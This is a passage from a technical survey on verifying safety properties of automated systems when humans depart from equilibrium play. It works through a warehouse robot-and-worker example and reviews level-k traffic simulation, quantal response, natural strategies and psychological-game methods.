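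When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models responded accurately at up to ten levels, while most people manage only two or three. The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past choices. People do respond to what they see others do, as the falling guesses in repeated beauty contests show.

### Simulated people in a safety case

A verifier who uses a language model to simulate the human can mispredict how people will play. Engel and colleagues found that two copies of GPT-4 cooperated with each other more than GPT-4 and the students did, so a verifier who had simulated the students with a second copy would have predicted too much cooperation.

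How the simulated person plays also depends on which model the verifier picks and how they word the prompt. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had models play a game in which each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and can claim to have a higher one. Bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73% across models. Rewording the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 8% to at least 65% but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had to correct their first results because their software had replaced some empty answers with fixed moves without warning.

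A language model that closely matches human play in a famous game may not match it elsewhere, so the match is weak evidence. The training data probably includes descriptions of the beauty contest and its usual results, but nobody has published results for the system that the verifier is trying to model. A model may also match people's average answer while its own answers vary too little, which is a problem for a safety property because the unusual driver may matter more than the average one. Teo made the Qwen models' answers more varied by changing their settings, but this did not reproduce the mixture of reasoning levels found among people.

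Language models can be useful predictors when researchers check them against human choices, as Manning and Horton did with 1,500 games. Teo cites work in which training a model on past social-science experiments brought its answers 36% closer to people's. A verifier could use such a model to find situations worth testing on people, but its simulated choices are not evidence of what people will do.

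### Beliefs about an opponent that changes

Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs about the other players. People have much less experience with AI systems than with other people, and they have misjudged them in experiments. Students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment expected ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 to reason more than they did, while many of the students in Engel and colleagues' experiment expected GPT-4 to retaliate less than it did. People can also be wrong about whether their opponent is an AI. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, two thirds of the participants who faced a human guessed afterwards that they had faced an AI.

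A choice that wins against one model can also lose against a newer one. In the three-player beauty contest, the students' average choice of 23 beats two opponents who choose 50. But Teo cites a 2025 study in which language models guessed about 18 on average. Against two opponents who choose 18, the target is 13.1 and 23 loses. Someone who had learned to beat the older models would need to choose a lower number, and might not realize this until they lost.

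Drivers at the three-car crossing could have the same problem. Suppose a software update makes an automated car slightly less likely to yield. A driver who had rightly learned to go may now do better to yield, but sees no reason to change because the car looks the same.

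## One safety property checked under different models of the human

A verifier can reach a different result by changing only the model of the human, while keeping the system, the payoffs and the safety property fixed. The invented warehouse example below shows how. Its laboratory parameters are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them among warehouse workers.

A robot reaches an aisle just as a worker wants to cross it, and each must choose without seeing the other's choice. The robot gets 3 if it enters and 1 if it waits, whatever the worker does. The worker can look first, which always gives 2, or step out without looking. Stepping out gives the worker 6 if the robot waits, because of a speed bonus, and 0 if the robot enters, because the worker has to jump back. Each cell shows the robot's payoff first.

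| | Look | Step out |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Wait | 1, 2 | 1, 6 |

The safety property is that the robot never enters while the worker steps out without looking, or G ¬(enter ∧ step out).

### The proof

Entering is the robot's dominant action, and a worker facing an entering robot gets 2 from looking and 0 from stepping out. "Enter, look" is therefore the only equilibrium, even if the players can randomise, so the property passes the A-Nash test.

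Brice defines rational verification slightly differently, with the system's strategy fixed in advance and only the other players free to choose. This definition suits a robot that simply follows its program. The property also holds under it, because looking is the only best response to a robot that always enters.

Both versions assume that the worker correctly expects the robot to enter. If the worker instead believes the robot will wait with probability w, stepping out is worth 6w on average, which is better than looking whenever w is above 1/3. A worker might well put w that high, for instance because most machines that work near people stop for them.

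### Workers who misjudge the robot

A level-1 worker expects the robot to choose at random. Stepping out is then worth 3 on average and looking is worth 2, so this worker steps out every time. The real robot always enters, so every encounter violates the property. A level-2 worker looks, because they expect a level-1 robot, which enters.

The cognitive hierarchy model mixes these types. With a mean of 1.61 steps, the median estimate from beauty contests, 20% of workers are at level 0 and step out half the time, and 32% are at level 1 and always step out. Level-2 workers put the chance that the other player waits at about 19%, so they look. Camerer and colleagues proved that once players at one level choose a pure equilibrium action, all higher levels choose it too, so everyone above level 2 also looks. The worker therefore steps out in 10% + 32% = 42% of encounters.

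Camerer and colleagues found that means between 1 and 2 explained the results of nearly 100 games. The property fails badly across this whole range, with violations in 55% of encounters at a mean of 1 and 34% at a mean of 2.

Kneeland's ring games suggest that up to 29% of workers might not look. In those games, 71% of subjects were rational and expected others to be rational, and workers like them would look, provided they knew the robot's payoffs. The share who don't look could be smaller, because someone with no theory of the robot may still look out of caution. The 29% figure is lower than 42% because the cognitive hierarchy model puts 52% of people below level 2.

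The level-1 prediction also depends on how workers feel about risk. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) gave some players a choice between a safe action that paid 160 or 200 and a risky one that paid 10 or 370. Players who are indifferent to risk would take the risky action at least half the time in every quantal response equilibrium. The actual players took it only 35% of the time. To measure risk aversion, the researchers modeled the utility of a payoff x as x^(1−r), where r = 0 means indifference to risk, and estimated r at 0.42 to 0.44 in three sets of experiments.

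For a level-1 worker, looking becomes the better choice once r is above about 0.37. With r at 0.43, only level-0 workers would step out, and violations in the cognitive hierarchy model would fall from 42% to 10%. But this correction is meant for payoffs measured in money. If the verifier chose 6, 2 and 0 to reflect how the worker feels about the outcomes, including their risk, the correction would count the worker's caution twice.

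### Workers who slip

Now take a worker who knows that the robot will enter but sometimes makes mistakes. Looking is worth 2 more than stepping out. With a precision λ of 2, the logit formula gives the chance of stepping out as

1 / (1 + e^(2 × 2)) = 1.8%.

The worker meets the robot repeatedly, so the risk of a violation adds up even though the result for a single encounter seems close to the equilibrium. Over 50 independent encounters, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.982^50, or about 60%.

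The choice of λ = 2 is arbitrary, and the effect of any λ depends on the scale of the payoffs. If the verifier rescaled the payoffs to 30, 10, 60, 20 and 0 and kept λ at 2, the model would predict fewer than one slip in 200 quadrillion encounters.

A single λ also hides differences between workers. *Homogeneity Bias* notes that most experimenters estimate one value for a whole pool of subjects, although large groups of people are likely to vary. Suppose half the workers have a λ of 1 and half a λ of 3. The first group slips in 12% of encounters and the second in 0.25%, so the overall rate is about 6%, compared with 1.8% if every worker had the average λ of 2. Over 50 encounters, a worker from the first group is almost certain to slip at least once, while one from the second has a 12% chance. Slips may also not be independent, since a tired worker may make several in one shift.

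### Repairing beliefs and repairing noise

The company could change the worker's payoffs in two ways. It could drop the speed bonus, which would cut the payoff from 6 to 1 for stepping out when the robot waits. Looking would then be dominant, because it gives 2 and stepping out gives at most 1. Or the company could make workers fill in a long form whenever they step out in front of an entering robot, which would lower that payoff from 0 to −2. When the robot enters, the gap between the payoffs for looking and stepping out would then double from 2 to 4.

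The table shows how often the worker would step out under each model, and so how often the property would fail.

| Model of the worker | Original | No speed bonus | Form to fill in | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, mean 1.61 | 42% | 10% | 26% | 10% |
| Upper limit from Kneeland's subjects | 29% | 7% | 29% | 7% |
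| Logit, correct beliefs, λ = 2 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Logit, level-1 beliefs, λ = 2 | 88% | 4.7% | 50% | 0.7% |

Once the bonus is dropped, no expectation about the robot can justify stepping out, so a mistaken belief can no longer lead a rational worker to do it. This argument assumes only first-order rationality, so the upper limit falls from 29% to 7%. The reduction has to be large enough, though. With a reward of 3, a level-1 worker would look, but a worker more than two-thirds sure that the robot would wait would still step out.

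Dropping the bonus does not change the 1.8% for a worker who already knows that the robot will enter, because this worker never expected the bonus and the gap between looking and stepping out is still 2.

The form reduces that 1.8% to 0.03%. It also helps a little with mistaken beliefs, because stepping out is now the better choice only if the worker thinks the robot will wait more than half the time. A level-1 worker, who puts the chance at exactly half, no longer has a reason to prefer either action. But a worker who is certain that the robot will wait doesn't expect to fill in the form, so no penalty of this kind, however large, would change that worker's choice, though a sign explaining that the robot doesn't stop might.

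The evidence for the two repairs also differs in strength. Dropping the bonus relies on people choosing a dominant action they can see. Most people do this in simple payoff tables, but in some experiments up to 27% of the players in one role chose a dominated action. The form relies on higher stakes reducing mistakes by the amount the logit formula predicts. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior* (McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey, 1999) tested this by changing the size of the payoffs in games with two actions per player while keeping the Nash equilibria the same, and found little support for the predicted effects. A verifier could reasonably expect the form to reduce slips, but not by a factor of 54.

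The company can't work out which repair it needs by counting violations alone, because a worker who misjudges the robot and one who slips both step out. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) separated the two causes by having people choose an action and also asking what they expected their opponent to do. Subjects played six versions of matching pennies with different prizes for one player, repeating each version several times without feedback.

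Friedman and Ward then calculated what people would have done if they had always best-responded to their stated beliefs, and what they would have done with correct beliefs but noisy choices. Neither calculation came close to the actual choices, so both mistaken beliefs and noisy choices mattered. Noise mattered more for the player whose prize varied, and mistaken beliefs mattered more for the opponent. People were also more likely to choose an action when its expected payoff rose, which gives some support to the idea behind the form.

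The company could ask its workers the same kind of question. A worker who steps out believing there is a 60% chance that the robot will wait has misjudged the robot. A worker who steps out despite believing there is no chance it will wait acted by mistake or has motives that the payoffs don't include.

### Why "never" has to become a probability

No finite penalty makes the original property true of a logit worker. Suppose that in every encounter, whatever has happened before, the worker steps out with at least some fixed probability ε. The chance of getting through n encounters without a violation is then at most

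(1 − ε)^n,

which shrinks to zero as n grows. Over unlimited encounters, a violation is therefore almost certain, meaning that it has probability 1. The encounters needn't be independent, as long as the probability never falls below ε. The same argument covers any person and any system in which one human action can cause the violation, provided that the opportunity keeps recurring.

A small ε only delays the violation. With a slip rate of 1.8%, the chance of at least one violation reaches 99% after about 250 encounters. With the form in place, reaching 99% takes about 14,000 encounters. Even at one slip in a million, the chance would reach 99% within ten days at a company with half a million encounters a day.

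Learning can prevent an eventual violation only if slips become rare quickly enough. Suppose the worker's chance of slipping is 1.8% in the first encounter and 1.8% divided by n in the nth. A violation is still almost certain to happen eventually, because these chances add up to infinity. If the chance is instead 1.8% divided by n², the total is finite and the worker has a 97% chance of never slipping. But to rely on this, the verifier would need evidence that people keep improving at that rate indefinitely.

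The verifier therefore has to replace "never" with a probability bound over a stated period, such as "with probability at least 99%, no violation occurs in 50 encounters". The original design fails this test, with a 40% chance of no violation. The design with the form also fails, at 98.3%, but widening its payoff gap from 4 to 4.3 would make it pass.

Software can already check such bounds using probabilistic model checking. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) surveys the method. The equilibrium queries in PRISM-games don't allow for mistakes, so to model a worker who sometimes makes them, a verifier has to put the worker's choice probabilities into the model directly.

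Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*, make a similar change from guarantees to probabilities. They study an agent that occasionally issues a different command from the one it intended. For example, a robot building an arch from blocks may pick up the wrong block or put it in the wrong place. They find the strategy with the highest probability of achieving the goal, rather than one that is certain to achieve it. The same mathematics could describe a human worker's slips.

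In their model, the probability of a slip depends on the situation and the intended action, but no formula links it to the payoff lost by slipping. If workers slip in 1.8% of encounters whatever the penalty, the form has no effect on safety. Under the logit formula, by contrast, a payoff gap of 7 would pass the 99% test over 10,000 encounters. A verifier should ask for evidence of how often workers slip when the stakes are high before accepting that such a small gap would make the aisle safe.

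### When the equilibrium is too gloomy

Equilibrium analysis can also reject a system that would work. Suppose a box has fallen into the aisle, and workers pass it one at a time. Each can walk around it for a payoff of 0 or clear it for a payoff of −1. In equilibrium, nobody clears it, so the property F(cleared), "somebody eventually clears the box", fails.

With noisy workers, unlimited encounters now help the system. If λ is 2, each worker has a 12% chance of clearing the box. The chance that somebody has cleared it is 92% after 20 workers pass, and it approaches 100% as more do. A company that trusted the equilibrium might send a second robot to clear boxes, which would create more of the encounters the company was trying to make safe.

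Relying on mistakes to keep the aisle clear would be unwise, however. Training that raised λ to 4 would make the crossing safer, but each worker would then clear the box only 1.8% of the time, and the chance that it was gone after 20 workers would fall to 30%.

People's motives are a better reason to expect the property to hold. Players in the centipede game often continue a profitable exchange that would end immediately in equilibrium, and some continue even at the last move, when doing so loses them money. If workers would rather clear the box than leave it for a colleague, the payoff of −1 is wrong. With the correct payoff, clearing the box is a best response, and the property holds in equilibrium.

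## Verification methods that assume less than equilibrium

A verifier who doubts that people play an equilibrium can treat the human as an adversary who might do anything, but must then reject every system that one reckless person could make unsafe. Other methods drop just one part of the equilibrium assumption, though only some of these methods produce a proof.

### Simulated traffic with level-k drivers

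Developers of automated cars test their control programs in simulated traffic, which needs simulated drivers. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) used the level-k model to build such drivers for a three-lane highway. Unlike equilibrium, the level-k model does not assume that drivers have correct beliefs about one another.

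Li and colleagues' level-0 driver stays in lane at a steady speed and brakes if the car ahead gets too close. To create a level-1 driver, they trained a single car among level-0 drivers by reinforcement learning, in which the car tried out actions and shifted towards those that earned more reward. The reward gave a weight of 10,000 to keeping other cars out of a safety zone around the car, 5 to speed, and 1 each to keeping a distance from the car ahead and to avoiding unnecessary manoeuvres. They then filled the road with level-1 drivers and trained a level-2 driver among them.

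They used this traffic to test two control programs adapted from earlier research. Neither program had any safety-zone violations among level-0 drivers, who never change lanes. But in a mixture of 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, with 20 cars on the road, one program had a violation in 31.8% of the 200-second runs. Adjusting its settings for maximum safety only reduced this to 27.5%. Many violations occurred when two cars changed lanes at the same moment. A violation isn't necessarily a crash, but a developer who had tested only against level-0 drivers would not have seen any violations.

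Within the simulation, the 31.8% has a margin of error of about one percentage point, because Li and colleagues ran each setting 10,000 times. The figure has little support as a prediction about real traffic, because they took the mixture of levels from a laboratory study of coordination games and didn't compare their simulated drivers with recorded driving. In the laboratory, a person's level in one kind of game often doesn't predict their level in another.

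*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to junctions without traffic lights. Reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation, so Tian and colleagues built the levels by search. At each step, a driver considers every sequence of four actions over the next second and picks the one with the highest reward, given what drivers one level down would do. Because this search is slow, they trained a neural network to copy its choices. They let the partly trained network drive, and whenever it chose differently from the search, they added the search's choice to the training data. The final network agreed with the search 97.8% of the time on test data.

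A level-0 driver at these junctions treats all other cars as stationary and so drives aggressively. A level-1 driver expects this aggression and drives cautiously, and a level-2 driver expects caution and drives aggressively. Three level-1 drivers sometimes block one another indefinitely, and level-2 drivers sometimes collide.

Tian and colleagues tested a simple program that makes a car yield to any other car on a conflicting path within a set distance. When all the other drivers were level-1, a distance of 6 to 7.5 metres worked well because they nearly always yielded, but it caused many collisions when there were level-2 drivers. Distances of 11.5 to 13 metres worked acceptably in all the traffic they tested. A longer distance was not always safer. In one run, the program's car stopped inside a roundabout for a distant car and was hit by a car on its left whose driver expected it to continue.

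They also tested a program that estimates each nearby driver's level. It compares what the driver did with what a level-1 and a level-2 driver would have done, and raises the probability of the level that matches more closely. One matching action raises that probability from 50% to 62%. This program did better than the simple one, but the test favoured it because the simulated traffic contained only level-1 and level-2 drivers, as the program assumes.

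Unlike the highway study, this one compared the simulated cars with real traffic. When they started from the same positions as the cars in two recorded scenes, they moved much as the real ones had. Their average speed also changed with the number of cars much as it did in 56 recorded scenes, although the simulated cars were slower. This is some evidence that the simulated cars move realistically, but it hardly tests whether real drivers reason in levels or how often they misjudge one another.

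Neither study offers a proof, although both have "verification" in their titles. A simulation samples only some of the model's runs, whereas a proof covers all of them. Even if 10,000 simulated runs contained no violation, the model's true violation rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Planning against people who make mistakes

Milec and colleagues studied how a perfectly rational machine should play against a person who chooses by quantal response. Their model drops the assumption of exact best response for the human but keeps it for the machine.

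Their paper distinguishes two solutions. In a *quantal Nash equilibrium*, the machine best-responds to the person's choice probabilities, and the person responds noisily to the machine's strategy. In a *quantal Stackelberg equilibrium*, the machine commits to a strategy first, taking into account how the person's probabilities will change in response. Committing first brings no advantage when both players are fully rational and one's gain is the other's loss, but it can help against a noisy player.

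Suppose the machine can play X or Y, the person can play A or B, and whatever the machine gains the person loses. X gives the machine 0 against A and 10 against B. Y gives it −0.1 against either, so X dominates Y. If the machine always plays X, the person loses 10 by choosing B and, with a precision λ of 1, almost never chooses it, so the machine earns almost nothing. If the machine plays X only 13% of the time, the person does just 1.3 worse on average by choosing B instead of A. The person then chooses B 21% of the time, and the machine earns 0.19 on average. The machine earns more by mostly playing the dominated action because the person chooses B more often when it loses them less.

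A safety engineer would instead want a strategy that makes dangerous mistakes rare by making them sharply reduce the other player's payoff. The calculation is the same once the machine's payoff is redefined as safety, but it is computationally hard. Milec and colleagues proved that finding a quantal Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. Finding a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard in games with several moves and hidden information, even if one player's gain is the other's loss.

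They therefore tested faster approximate methods. In one, the simulated opponent plays a quantal response with some probability and a best response otherwise, so the machine doesn't rely entirely on mistakes. On a card game with almost 100 million possible histories, this method earned 2.41 more against a quantal opponent than perfect play by both sides would give, compared with 1.19 for an approximate Nash strategy. But a perfect opponent could gain 3.85 against it, compared with 0.12 against the Nash strategy. A system designed around people's mistakes can thus be much more vulnerable to someone who doesn't make them. All the opponents in these tests were simulated.

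Checking a finished system can be much easier than designing one. If the machine's strategy is fixed and only one person responds to it, a verifier can calculate the person's choice probabilities by working backward from the last move. This calculation still assumes that the person knows the machine's strategy, and the students who misjudged ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not know it.

When several people respond to one another, the verifier again needs an equilibrium. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, found that adding risk aversion to noise can make an equilibrium easier to compute. Each player in their model imagines an adversary who shifts the other players' probabilities to the player's disadvantage. Each shift carries a penalty for the adversary, which is smaller if the player is more risk-averse. The players then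 choose noisily, as in quantal response.

For two players with logit noise and one particular form of the penalty, an equilibrium is efficiently computable whenever

τ₁ × τ₂ ≥ λ₁ × λ₂,

where τ measures a player's risk aversion and λ their precision. If the players are alike, τ must be at least as large as λ. The condition doesn't involve the game's payoffs, so the same players qualify in every two-player game. Simple learning rules of the kind that normally reach only correlated equilibria then find the answer. Mazumdar and colleagues extend the result, under stricter conditions, to more players and to games that move between states for a limited number of steps. But a game may have other equilibria that the method doesn't find, and a safety property could fail in one of them.

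Mazumdar and colleagues matched average human play to within 1% in 13 laboratory games, 12 of them from Selten and Chmura's experiment, using parameter values that satisfy the condition. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because they chose the values separately for each game. Average play in a two-player game with two actions each is only two numbers, and the model has four parameters to fit them, a τ and a λ for each player. Predicting play in one game with values fitted to the other 12 would be a much better test.

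### Plans simple enough to follow

A strategy in a verification tool can specify a different action for each of thousands of situations. People would rarely come up with such a plan, and can't remember or follow it. *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2017) therefore considers only *natural strategies*, which are short lists of rules. The player follows the first rule on the list whose condition holds.

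One of their examples is a ticket machine:

1. If you have no ticket and have not selected one, select one.
2. If you have no ticket and have selected one, pay.
3. Otherwise, do nothing.

They measure a plan's complexity by counting the symbols in its conditions, written in logic, which gives 10 for this plan. A designer can then check whether the customer has a plan of complexity 10 or less that eventually produces a ticket, whatever anyone else does. If no such plan exists, most people may find the machine useless, even if a more complex plan would work.

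The verifier tries each list of rules within the limit, deletes from the model every step that the list does not allow, and runs an ordinary model checker on what remains. For a fixed limit, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model. If the limit is part of the input, the problem is NP-complete even for a single claim about what someone can achieve.

The method proves what a person *could* do. It doesn't assume that people can plan without limit, but it does assume that they find a good plan and follow it without slips. It is therefore better suited to showing that a system is usable than to showing that it is safe. For example, a child who has no simple plan that is certain to open a medicine dispenser may still open it by pressing buttons at random.

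Counting symbols is also a crude measure of difficulty. The ticket plan drops from 10 symbols to 5 if it begins with "if you have a ticket, do nothing", because the later rules no longer need to mention the ticket. The customer does the same things in both versions. Jamroga and colleagues support the idea with general observations about human limits and don't test which plans people can learn.

The longer article *Natural strategic ability* (2019), by the same three researchers, applies the idea to rational verification by having players choose natural strategies that form a Nash equilibrium. Restricting players to natural strategies makes rational verification significantly less complex. However, requiring an equilibrium brings back the assumption that everyone picks the best available plan given what the others do.

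*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) adds a resource requirement for each action and a budget that players can't refill. It also lets goals be partly achieved, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, a drone must carry an object to a rescue zone and avoid a hostile drone. Moving right uses 3 units of battery and climbing uses 2, so with a budget of 5 the drone can do each once. A plan that ignored the battery might be short enough to follow but impossible to complete.

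Aruta and colleagues implemented the method for their logic, HumanATL, in VITAMIN, an open-source model checker. Checking took longer with more players and more complex plans, and they limited the search to five steps for plans that depend on past events. They tested the software on generated models and the drone example, with no human participants. The costs could represent mental effort as well as battery power, but someone would first have to measure how much effort each action takes.

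### Payoffs that depend on expectations

A responder in the ultimatum game who turns down $2 out of $10 may be punishing the proposer for being unkind. Whether an offer seems unkind can depend on what the players expected of each other. *Psychological games* account for this by making payoffs depend on beliefs as well as actions. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype that adds such games to PRISM-games.

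In their ultimatum game, a fair proposal gives each player 5. A greedy one gives the proposer 9 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and nothing to either if the responder rejects. To each player's material payoff they add

θ × (own kindness to the other) × (the other's kindness to oneself),

where θ measures how much the player cares about returning kindness or unkindness. Two unkind acts multiply to a positive number, so a player with a positive θ gains something from answering unkindness with unkindness.

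Suppose the proposal is greedy and both players expect the responder to accept. With the payoffs in the PRISM-games model, the responder gets 1 − 9θ from accepting and 9θ from rejecting, so accepting is better if θ is below 1/18, or about 0.056. If both players expect a rejection, the payoffs are 1 − 11.25θ and 11.25θ, and accepting is better only if θ is below about 0.044. A responder with a θ of 0.05 should therefore do whichever both players expect.

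This drops the assumption that payoffs depend only on what happens. It still requires people to best respond and their beliefs to be correct at every order, so what they expect, and what they think others expect, must match what people do. In the example with θ = 0.05, either expectation would be correct once people acted on it, so requiring correct beliefs doesn't determine how the responder will react to a greedy proposal.

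The software searches for an equilibrium by considering every combination of sets of actions, one set per player, that the players might use with positive probability. For each combination, it looks for probabilities that satisfy the equilibrium conditions and give the largest sum of payoffs. Three players have 27 combinations if they have two actions each, and 29,791 if they have five. In games with several stages, the software works backwards from the end, and payoffs at each stage can depend only on expectations about that stage, so the model can't represent a driver who is still angry about being cut off at the previous junction.

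Kwiatkowska and colleagues also apply the method to traffic, beginning with a car and a pedestrian at a crossing, to show how expectations can encourage safe behaviour. They cite experiments that reproduced predictions of psychological games, but a verifier would still need a value of θ for the pedestrians at a particular crossing. They describe an earlier, conventional game-theoretic study of a crossing in Norway, where road users' behaviour matched an equilibrium in which they broke traffic laws. Experienced road users may well settle into an equilibrium, but not necessarily the one that the designer or lawmakers intended.

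### Habits and the effort of changing them

Standard game theory assumes that thinking and changing habits take no effort. Hyland's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drops this assumption. People in Hyland's model weigh their expected payoff against the mental effort of departing from their prior beliefs and habits. A *free-energy equilibrium* extends the model to several such players, each of whom may see only part of the situation.

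In the simplest one-player models of this general type, the probability of an action is proportional to

(habitual probability of the action) × e^(λ × expected payoff).

If all actions are equally habitual, this is the logit formula. With a λ of 2 and no habit, a warehouse worker who knows that the robot will enter steps out in 1.8% of encounters. A worker who has looked first 95% of the time in the past steps out in only 0.1%, and one who has looked first only 5% of the time does so in 26%. The payoffs, precision and beliefs are the same in all three cases, so a verifier who left out habit could be wrong by a factor of more than ten in either direction.

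The first half of the thesis covers formal verification for perfectly rational players, and the second half introduces free-energy equilibria. The chapter on these equilibria is theoretical. To use them in a safety case, a verifier would have to measure people's habits as well as their payoffs, and repeat these measurements after any change in training.

### Checking every undominated action

A verifier can avoid predicting people's beliefs by deleting only dominated actions, which no belief could justify. An ordinary model checker then covers every combination of the remaining actions. If the property holds, it holds for level-1 and level-2 players, pessimists and optimists, and people whose beliefs change from day to day, as long as they don't choose a dominated action.

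In the warehouse example without the speed bonus, looking is the worker's only undominated action, so the property holds. With the bonus, stepping out is also undominated and the property fails, although it held in the only equilibrium. The verifier could still show that the property holds for the original design by first deleting waiting, the robot's dominated action, because stepping out is dominated in the smaller game. But this second round of deletion assumes that the worker has also ruled out waiting.

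The rounds correspond to the orders of rationality in Kneeland's ring games, where 93% of subjects reached the first order but only 71% the second. Each extra round lets the verifier prove more properties, but the proofs apply to fewer people. These percentages fall even faster when equilibrium actions look unattractive, as in Jin's games, so stopping after one round is much easier to defend than continuing.

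Games with several moves need a different test, because the result of an action also depends on what happens later. For each action, the verifier can calculate the best result that could follow it and the worst result that a player who continues sensibly could get. If the best result of one action is worse than the worst result of another, the verifier can delete the first. This test is close to Shengwu Li's obvious dominance, so it tends to delete actions that people can easily see are bad. In the merging example, a driver facing the merged car gets 1 from braking and −100 from keeping speed. Deleting "keep speed" at that point is enough to prove there is no crash, without assuming anything about what anyone believes.

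In the centipede game, passing might pay more or less than taking at each of the first five moves, so the verifier must allow both. It now rejects the claim that the pile never exceeds $5, which held in every equilibrium but was false in 96% of the American chess players' games. The verifier also can't prove that the pile will ever grow, even though the pile nearly always grew. At the last move, taking dominates passing if people want only money, so the verifier would delete passing. But 37% of the chess players who reached that move passed, so the method still depends on having the right payoffs.

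The proof also needs an allowance for people who choose a dominated action anyway. If this happens with probability at most δ in each encounter, the chance of a violation within n encounters is at most n × δ, even if the mistakes aren't independent. With a δ of 0.1%, the limit is 5% over 50 encounters. In ring games, 1% to 5% of people missed a dominant action that was plainly visible, and even 1% would raise the limit to 50%. The verifier therefore still has to measure how often people choose dominated actions, although the proof doesn't require knowing their beliefs.

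| Method | What it drops | What it still assumes | What it produces | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k traffic | Correct beliefs | Nearly best responses to the level below | Failure rates in a simulation | Two recorded scenes and average speeds, for junctions only |
| Planning against quantal players | The human's exact best response | The human knows the machine's strategy | A strategy for the machine | None in the tests, which used simulated opponents |
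| Risk-averse quantal equilibrium | Exact best response and indifference to risk | Players know one another's choice probabilities | One equilibrium, possibly of several | Average play in 13 games, fitted separately |
| Natural strategies | Unlimited planning | People find a suitable plan and follow it without slips | A proof that a simple plan exists or doesn't | None |
| Psychological games | Payoffs that ignore expectations | Best response and correct beliefs | An equilibrium and its payoffs | Earlier experiments on such games |
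| Free-energy equilibrium | Effortless thinking | Sensible choice once effort counts as a cost | A definition of equilibrium | None in the chapter that defines it |
| Undominated actions | Any particular beliefs about others | Correct payoffs and no dominated actions | A proof | Ring games and auctions |
| Human as adversary | Every assumption about rationality | Only the list of possible actions | A proof, but for fewer systems | Not needed |

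### Level-k and QRE in a model checker

Kwiatkowska and colleagues list PRALINE, EAGLE and EVE as other verification tools that support Nash equilibria. Neither PRISM-games nor any of these three uses level-k or QRE as a solution concept. A verifier who wants to use these models has to supply the choice probabilities, as with the warehouse worker who slips.

For level-k, the model checker can do most of the calculation itself:

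1. Write the level-0 choice probabilities into the model for everyone except one player.
2. Ask for the strategy that gives this player the highest expected payoff. Only one player is now making decisions, so this is a standard query and needs no equilibrium.
3. Repeat this for each role to get all the level-1 strategies, then write them into the model and continue to level 2.
4. Check the safety property against the real system, with the human at each level in turn.

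This method gives an exact probability for each level, while a simulation gives only an estimate. It works only if the model is small enough, and a highway with 20 cars is far too large. The probabilities also depend on the choice of level 0, so the verifier should repeat the steps with more than one choice.

QRE is harder because everyone's probabilities depend on everyone else's. If players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, the verifier can work backwards, as in agent QRE. If they move at the same time, several solutions may exist, and a proof should cover all of them.

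If the verifier knows λ only roughly, it can model each human choice probability as a range instead of a single number, then use a method like He and Parker's to search for the worst case within those ranges. The resulting range of violation probabilities can be too wide to be useful. If the verifier knows only that the warehouse worker's λ lies between 1 and 3, the chance of a violation within 50 encounters could be anywhere from 12% to near certainty.
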